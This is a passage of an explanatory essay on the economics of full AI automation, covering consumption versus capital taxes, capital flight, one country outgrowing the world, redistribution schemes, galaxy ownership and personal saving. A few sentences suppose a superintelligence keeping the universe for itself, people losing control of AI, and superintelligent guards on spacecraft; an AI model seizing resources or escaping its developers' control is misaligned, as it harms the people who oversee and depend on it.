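| Tax on spending | $800 | $11,029 | 13.8 times as much |
| Tax on returns | $1,000 | $4,046 | 4.0 times as much |

The spending tax takes a fifth of what she buys, whenever she buys it, so it gives her no reason to save less. The tax on returns makes waiting much less attractive, especially when returns are high. It would leave her with 21 percent less after ten years if her investments earned 5 percent a year, and 71 percent less if they earned 30 percent.

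This is why Trammell and Patel say that a flat consumption tax, shared equally among everyone, causes no inefficiency in the simplest model of an automated economy. Taxing capital does. In that model output is proportional to the number of machines, so growth depends on how much people save:

Growth = ((1 − tax rate) × return − ρ)/η

With a return of 30 percent and the values used earlier for impatience (ρ, 2 percent) and the preference for smooth consumption (η, 2), the economy grows 14 percent a year without the tax and 6.5 percent a year if the government takes half of all returns. After twenty years, the untaxed economy is nearly 14 times its original size and the taxed one about 3.5 times. In an economy that grows mainly through better technology for workers, the same tax would make people poorer but wouldn't permanently slow growth.

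A person who owns nothing might still prefer the smaller economy. Fast growth benefits her only if someone shares the gains, and a consumption tax may redistribute little at first, because the richest people could save almost everything and pay almost no tax for decades. Their wealth and the power it brings would keep growing. Trammell and Patel add that investors might put off spending until a government lowered the tax.

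For existing owners, a new consumption tax works much like a one-time levy on their wealth. A 25 percent tax on prices cuts what their money can buy by a fifth, however long they wait to spend it, even though they keep full legal title to it. Owners who saw the tax coming would want to spend as much as possible before it took effect.

Trammell and Patel still favour high, progressive taxes on capital, because they want to spread ownership and political power as well as income. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they planned, so taxing it probably does less to discourage saving than taxing the living. They would also subsidise small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment for every baby.

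### How far land taxes reach

Even a land tax, which does the least harm to growth, can't raise more than the land earns. A government that took everything natural resources earn would have only about 5 percent of income to distribute. Urban land raises this figure because people pay to live and work near one another, though Trammell and Patel think this premium would fade if capital could operate equally well anywhere. To tax only the land, officials also have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

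Sharing out 5 percent would hardly reduce inequality, but it could give everyone plenty to live on. If the world became a hundred times richer, an equal share of that 5 percent would be five times today's average income. A government willing to share the proceeds could therefore use limited taxes to keep everyone comfortable while leaving the largest fortunes almost untouched.

### Why capital can leave

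High returns would let investors quickly shift their capital to a country with lower taxes by building their next machines there. Full automation would also let them build in places with no skilled workers, and perhaps in international waters or space, where no country collects taxes.

Ordinary homeowners cannot move their houses abroad to avoid taxes. Unless countries cooperate, taxes might therefore fall more heavily on these families than on people with billions to invest, who can move their money.

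International cooperation on tax has sometimes worked. Trammell and Patel describe how the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy after a 2010 law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to tax the profits of large multinationals at no less than 15 percent. But in January 2026 the participating countries exempted American multinationals from two of the main rules, after pressure from Washington.

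Tax havens are easy to threaten partly because they are small. Today a country can't produce much without many skilled people. If robots did the work, a low-tax country could attract capital, grow faster than other countries, and become too strong for them to punish.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares never change. But AI might let an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce still more output, so that a bigger economy grows faster. He illustrates this with the formula:

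Output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. One country starts with 60 percent of world output, and the rest of the world, treated as a single economy, has 40 percent. If the leader's output is on course to become infinite in year 30, its share rises to 67 percent after 15 years, 86 percent after 27, and 98 percent a few months before year 30. Real growth would hit some physical limit first, but by then the other countries might hardly matter.

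A country with less than half of world output couldn't do this alone, since the others could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about 25 percent, though together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent.

Davidson thinks the best objection to the idea that one leading country could outgrow the rest is that other countries would copy its technology. American AI would probably be most profitable if it directed workers and factories all over the world, and the new robots would then be built in places like Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the others only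 with a determined, well-coordinated effort, perhaps after a small group had seized power.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Once AI did the research, no human employees would know the secrets well enough to leak them.

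This makes it very important where an owner holds her wealth. Shares in the leading country's companies would be worth most, but a foreign shareholder would depend on a government that no longer needed her country's trade or goodwill. People in other countries who invested only at home might keep everything they owned and still have a tiny share of the world's wealth. They also couldn't vote for the leading country to share its gains.

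### Income, or the machines themselves?

Trammell and Ho's June 2026 taxonomy runs from cash payments to shares with kill switches, and also includes private charity. They rank charity below cash payments because it gives people no control over capital. Free public services are another option, but they hardly change who controls the machines.

Trammell and Ho consider why the government should hand out shares rather than cash, since people could use the cash to buy shares. Some people given cash would save too little because they had always been able to rely on wages. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including those who would rather have spent the money, from a few people with robotic armies. And a large public fund could invest in private companies that aren't open to small savers.

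*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these ideas in one model. In the model, production needs hardware, such as computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Neither is much use without the other. Once AI can do all the thinking, software quickly becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck, so almost all income goes to the owners of hardware.

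Here is what they find each policy does to inequality in the long run, after full automation, if the government shares any revenue equally:

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for every citizen | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital or computing power | Unchanged | Falls |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Falls |
| Tax on land, energy or consumption | Unchanged | Falls less, or less reliably |
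| Tax on the use of AI models | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last policy, often called a token tax, could raise surprisingly little revenue if thinking becomes much more abundant than hardware. Suppose the two are equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of one half. With equal amounts of both, each earns half of all income, so a 50 percent tax on what AI software earns raises about 25 percent of national income. With a hundred times as much thinking as hardware, software earns only 1 percent of income and the tax raises half a percent. However, Growiec and his co-authors find that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run.

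The model assumes that software earns roughly what it adds to production. A company with the only good model could charge much more, and a token tax would then stay useful for longer. The model is deliberately vague about how people decide to save, so it can't show how much each policy would reduce growth. It also assumes that inequality in ownership stays stable if governments do nothing, whereas Trammell and Patel expect it to grow.

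Growiec and his co-authors stress that citizens must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Ownership became concentrated this way in Russia, where the government began giving citizens vouchers in 1992 that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and investors bought up the companies.

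In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, governments cap how many robots and computers the world builds, auction permits to build them, and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. Companies would find this harder to avoid than a tax on profits, since they would have to pay before building anything.

### Measures so far

Governments have begun to try small versions of some of these policies, mostly for reasons unrelated to full automation. In October 2025 a Californian health workers' union proposed a one-time 5 percent tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, for voters to decide on in 2026. It would apply to those who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so they couldn't avoid it by leaving later. Newspapers reported that several billionaires moved themselves or their businesses out of California in the weeks before that date.

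A fortune growing 14 percent a year would recover from a 5 percent tax in about five months, so a single tax of this size is a small threat to an owner who expects an AI boom. Repeated taxes would be a much greater threat, which may be why some people left instead of paying once.

A federal law of July 2025 created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each child citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up, and families can generally add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and children generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. The accounts resemble the proposal for shares in every citizen's name, but the government's deposit is tiny. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years. A child whose family also added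 $5,000 every year would have about $143,000, so the accounts could widen the gap between rich and poor children.

In August 2025 the American government also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. Any dividends would go to the Treasury, and citizens would benefit only if Congress spent the money on them.

Alaska has gone further, paying residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a state fund built from oil money. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each person's payment from around $2,050 to $1,022. Residents sued, but the state's supreme court ruled the next year that they had no automatic right to the full amount. The fund still had more than $50 billion. An Alaskan who had owned her share of the fund outright would have kept her whole dividend, though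 she might have sold that share years before.

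## What would wealth buy, and is it worth saving for?

An owner could keep all her claims through the transition and still have little use for the money. If automation makes housing, food and medicine cheap, a small sum will buy as much of them as she can use. But some people want things that nobody can ever have enough of, and a fortune could matter more to them than it does today.

### Wants that fade and wants that don't

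The curvature in the earlier formula for interest rates measures how fast the satisfaction from an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. With a curvature of 1, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount. Going from $50 million a year to $100 million is then as good as going from $50,000 to $100,000. With a curvature of 2, satisfaction approaches a ceiling. Doubling a person's consumption then provides half of all the satisfaction that more money could ever add, and multiplying it by 100 provides 99 percent.

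The benefit from each extra dollar spent on comfort and ordinary health care probably shrinks quickly, because a person can sleep in only one bed at a time and needs only one cure for a disease.

Positional goods are different because their value depends on having more or better than other people. In the discussion of Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Alexander quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, in which everyone has enough but Manhattan penthouses move even further out of the average person's reach. Even if everyone became 100 times richer, the same people would get the penthouses.

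Longer life may be the most important thing that people keep wanting more of. Kokotajlo doubts that someone who owned a whole planet, with superintelligent servants, would live much better than someone who owned half of one. A reader objected that the whole planet might keep its owner alive for twice as long, because any mind or body needs usable energy to keep running and a planet contains a limited amount. Kokotajlo agreed that this could make the whole planet almost twice as valuable, if lifespan depended on money and governments didn't guarantee it to everyone.

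Money might also buy abilities. Today people use intelligence and energy to make money but can't buy much intelligence with it. If technology made that possible, even a billionaire might give up most of his wealth to become several times smarter.

Altruistic and ideological aims can also grow without limit. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist would value a second galaxy as much as the first, and so would a believer who wants his faith to spread through space. The curvature for such aims is close to 0.

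### Alexander's reasons not to worry

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, from January 2025, Alexander gave several reasons to doubt that today's rich would remain the richest forever, or that it would matter if they did. He thought it quite likely that voters would tax large fortunes until those fortunes grew more slowly than the economy. People might also move into virtual worlds, where a basic income could buy enough computing power for any surroundings they liked. The rich would still own more old paintings and land on Earth, but he didn't find that kind of inequality very harmful.

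He also pointed out that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy. Billionaires who wanted to settle space would need colonists, and might have to attract them with better living conditions. Most people would then live among neighbours about as rich as they are. They might also live under an immortal ruler, so this is a much better response to worries about envy than to worries about power.

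Another of his examples is a good argument for saving. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold a year at first and everyone receives $50,000 a year from the state. After a year, a woman who invested half of her first payment has $25 million, while a friend who spent all of it has only the next $50,000. Alexander suspects that the widest gap might eventually be between people alive at the transition and people born centuries later, who would have had much less time to invest.

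A year later he wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* for well-off people who were frantically trying to get richer. He argued that anyone with a last chance to get rich also has a last chance to change the world, since people who can change the world can usually find someone to pay them for it. He suggested that future historians might study the people of this period as closely as we now study classical Athens. No one remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem in Jesus's time, but people still name churches and children after Veronica, who by tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face.

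Alexander's *Open Thread 415* (2026) restates the argument with numbers. If AI doesn't make human labour obsolete, it won't create a permanent underclass. If AI does make labour obsolete and the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could live as well as before if charity and government together redistributed 1 percent of all wealth. With millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough. In the United States, charity now redistributes about 2 percent of income and government about 25 percent.

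If the economy grew 100-fold and 1 percent of it were divided equally, each person would receive today's average income. That would be a large improvement for most of the world and a loss for a well-paid American with no savings, though many things might be cheaper by then. The $25,000 will grow 100-fold only if its owner can buy assets that keep up with the economy, and most people in the world own no stocks.

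Alexander concluded that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before the transition would buy little except pride. But he thought it was important not to be very poor, and that being enormously rich might open up some new options.

### Will the rich keep giving?

His argument assumes that people will keep sharing when they no longer have to. One reader replied that generosity towards distant strangers depends on culture, which advanced AI would probably change in ways nobody can predict. Owners who had stopped caring about everyone else might refuse to give even the tiny fraction required.

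Sharing across borders is especially doubtful. The American figures mostly describe Americans supporting other Americans. Rich countries give only about 0.3 percent of national income in foreign aid, which is less than the 1 percent needed after 100-fold growth but would be far more than enough after millionfold growth. A country without AI companies or shares in them might therefore have to wait for a lot of growth before foreign aid could keep its people comfortable.

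The Institute for Law & AI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a historical reason for optimism. Karl Marx saw industrial owners accumulating capital and power while wages came under pressure, and expected a crisis that would end capitalism. Wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower, and more people have political power. *Liberalism Forever* credits liberal institutions, including property rights and democratic government, with steering industrial countries away from what Marx predicted. This is good evidence against simply extending an alarming trend, but those institutions developed while owners still needed workers.

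Even if sharing continues, some people object to a few owners controlling nearly everything. Twenty people who owned 99 percent of the universe could keep everyone else comfortable and still waste what remained of their share on things that do nobody any good. One of Zvi's readers compared this to an AI that spares the solar system and turns everything beyond it into paperclips.

Alexander agrees that coups and rule by a tiny group are serious dangers, but he sees them as threats to freedom and democracy that a worried professional can't avert by becoming slightly richer. That is a sensible reply to someone choosing a career for the money, but it doesn't help someone who wants a say in how people use the rest of the universe, since having a say may require either wealth or votes.

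### Who would own the galaxies?

These disagreements became more specific in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and share control of it, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The project estimates that the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that each citizen's yearly dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

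The argument is about the epilogue, in which people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them. Rich people can trade their property on Earth for other people's galaxies, so wealth from before the transition becomes permanent ownership of much of the universe. Alexander says the project kept this material out of the main text because galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington.

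One critic ranked this future among the best few percent of those he expected, but refused to accept its inequality. If resources buy years of life, a person with one galaxy might live only a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand. He also feared that politicians would hear that a permanent underclass is acceptable and forget the condition that everyone in it must be rich. People who expect their present wealth to determine their place forever also have a reason to take reckless risks and oppose any safety measure that delays their gains. The scenario's creators share part of this worry. They would also reserve a tenth of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically, but the critic thought people would learn to exploit this rule.

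His main proposal was to ban people from selling their claims, much as the law stops them from selling their organs or most pension rights. Russia's vouchers show what can happen when poor people are allowed to sell a claim whose value they can't judge. The AI Futures Project suggests a milder rule, a waiting period before anyone can sell.

A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement on the Alignment Forum, doubted that most people would sell their shares. If everyone received a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, the reader argued, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

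Whether he is right depends on the price of a galaxy. Spacecraft could reach something like 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or 2.5 for each person alive. The world's total wealth is about $500 trillion. If all those galaxies were worth as much as everything people own now, each would cost $25,000, and buying nine tenths of them would take $450 trillion. But the price could be much lower, because most people may care very little about a place they will never see. At $250 a galaxy, the same purchase would cost $4.5 trillion, far less than the world's billionaires already own. So a few buyers could most easily acquire most of the tradable claims if people thought those claims were nearly worthless.

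A very low price could also make the purchase insecure. If a few people bought most of the universe for 1 percent of the world's wealth, a later government might declare the sales unfair and reverse them.

Another proposal is to leave most of space unclaimed for now. The critic would first divide up everything within 1,000 light-years and decide later who gets each shell beyond that. The AI Futures Project has suggested handing out a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends delaying decisions about space to keep options open. Waiting would let people correct a bad first division, though those who did well in it could use their advantage in the next. People might also make copies of themselves to collect more shares, unless the law counted all the copies as one person.

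Few laws cover the ownership of property in space. Bennett explains in *Property Rights in a Vacuum* that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating space but does not address private owners, and that a 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell the resources they extract there.

Enforcement would be harder still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might then decide that helping would take too many resources. It develops the AI Futures Project's idea that every spacecraft leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent guard, which would stay more powerful than the colonists and stop them from seizing what belonged to others. A flaw shared by all the guards could be disastrous, and Forethought would probably oppose the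 plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a few narrow rules.

Lermen thinks that expecting OpenAI shares to become tradable for moons and galaxies shows a lack of imagination. He asks why a superintelligence would give people the universe when it could keep it. Alexander again answers that its developers may have trained it to obey. Until this is settled, the prospect of owning a galaxy is a poor reason to spend less now.

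### The case against saving

Elon Musk has said that ordinary retirement saving may be pointless too. On Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026, he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because he expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have what he calls a universal high income. Musk is the world's richest person, so following this advice would not hurt him if it turned out to be wrong.

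Kokotajlo's case against saving doesn't require him to be so confident of abundance. He gave three kinds of reason in his reply to Laine:

- The new economy might not use money. It might be a command economy in which somebody simply decides who gets what.
- Savings might not carry over. People could lose control of AI or die in a war over it. Whoever controlled it might spread wealth more equally, or give it to people the leaders of the AI project liked.
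- Savings might carry over in full and still be worth less to their owner. Her personal wants would be easy to satisfy, and her money would hardly affect anything larger.

The last reason is the most original because it applies even if property law survives. Kokotajlo thought people were spending only billions of dollars to influence how AI develops, while savers were carrying roughly $100 trillion into the future. If the first figure is $10 billion, $1 million is a ten-thousandth of the money being spent to influence AI now, but only a hundred-millionth of the $100 trillion.

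Another reader thought this made the case for saving look too weak. A million dollars is two billionths of the world's $500 trillion in wealth, and a good investor might raise that share. If her wealth grew 12 percent a year while the world's grew 10 percent, her share would be 43 percent larger after 20 years. But a 30 percent chance of losing everything would almost exactly cancel that gain, leaving her expected share at about two billionths.

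A patient altruist also wouldn't have to compete with everyone for distant galaxies. People now spend less than 3 percent of their income on broadly altruistic causes, and hardly any of that on the distant future. Most owners might care mainly about Earth and happily trade distant galaxies for something closer. The reader guessed that the altruist could therefore have more than ten times the influence expected from her share of wealth.

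That would raise the two billionths to about 20 billionths. The reader compared this with giving the money to AI safety now. If an extra $10 billion would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point, $1 million would lower it by about one in a million, which is 50 times as much. The reader accepted that donating now was much better on these numbers but thought that other reasonable numbers could reverse the result. The guess about the extra $10 billion matters most, and there is very little evidence for it.

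### What is a saved dollar worth?

Someone saving for herself faces a simpler choice. She can enjoy a dollar now or invest it and enjoy the proceeds later. If she would be equally happy to have a given pleasure now or later, then for a small amount of saving:

Value of a saved dollar = p × growth of savings ÷ (growth of other income)^curvature

The value is measured in dollars spent now, so she should save if it is above 1. Here p is the chance that she is alive and somebody honours her claim. Other income is everything she could spend without these savings, such as wages, a state dividend or gifts.

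Suppose savings and other income both grow 100-fold, so a saved dollar becomes $100. With a curvature of 1, each of those dollars gives her a hundredth as much satisfaction as a dollar does now. This cancels the growth, so the saved dollar is worth p dollars to her now, where p is the chance that her claim survives, or 50 cents if she thinks the odds are even. With a curvature of 2, each future dollar gives her a ten-thousandth as much satisfaction, so the saved dollar is worth p/100 dollars, or half a cent at the same odds.

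| What happens | Curvature 0 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings and other income both grow 100-fold | 100p | p | p/100 |
| Savings grow 100-fold, other income stays the same | 100p | 100p | 100p |
| Savings grow 100-fold, other income falls by nine tenths | 100p | 1,000p | 10,000p |
| Savings don't grow, other income halves | p | 2p | 4p |

In the first row, Musk's advice suits anyone with ordinary wants. If a high income is coming anyway, extra savings add little to it, even if property rights are perfectly secure. For an aim with a curvature of 0, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, saving is better than personal spending whenever p is above 1 percent. But an altruist can also donate now, which may do much more good than saving or personal spending.

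The result reverses in the third row, where she has lost her job to AI, nobody shares the gains, and without her savings she has a tenth of her present income. If her claim survives and the curvature is 2, the first dollar she saved is worth 10,000 times as much as a dollar spent now. Laine, Trammell and Patel worry about this future, and it is the one in which savings would be most useful.

This future can affect her decision even if she thinks it is unlikely. Suppose she now spends $50,000 a year and sees a 1 percent chance that her savings will grow 100-fold while her other income falls to $5,000. With a curvature of 2, she can practically ignore the futures where everyone is rich. She should save until she could still spend $50,000 a year if her income fell, because at that point a 1 percent chance of $100 is worth as much to her as a dollar now. Covering the $45,000 gap takes $450 in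 today's savings for each year she expects to live after the transition, or $22,500 for fifty years. This happens to be close to the $25,000 in Alexander's example.

If she raised her estimate of the chance of the poor future to 10 percent, she should save about $77,000. The amount rises much more slowly than the probability because the first few thousand dollars are enough to protect her from real poverty. With a curvature of 1, she should save considerably more. These sums also assume that her savings grow 100-fold. If her savings grew only tenfold, she would need to save ten times as much to reach any given level of spending, though she would probably settle for a lower level.

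### Hard years before the good ones

Abundance might also come too late for people who lose their jobs early. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries to be automated could have a very bad time before the economy grows 100-fold. There could be many of them, and they could run out of money before conditions improve. He thinks it is worth having savings in case this happens.

The last row of the table describes such a period. Courts and banks would probably still be working normally, so p would be close to 1, and a saved dollar would be worth $2 to $4 even if it had earned nothing. The saver might do worse with shares if she had to sell after rising interest rates had cut their price. If the shares had lost half their value and her income had fallen by three quarters, a dollar saved in shares would be worth $2 with a curvature of 1 and $8 with a curvature of 2. A dollar in cash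 or a short-term bond would be worth twice as much.

The case for this kind of saving doesn't depend on any theory about galaxies or the law of the distant future. A woman who keeps two years' expenses in the bank and never needs them has given up some restaurant meals and perhaps a better car. If she follows Musk's advice not to save, and the universal high income arrives five years after her last pay cheque, she may have to sell her house to support herself until then.
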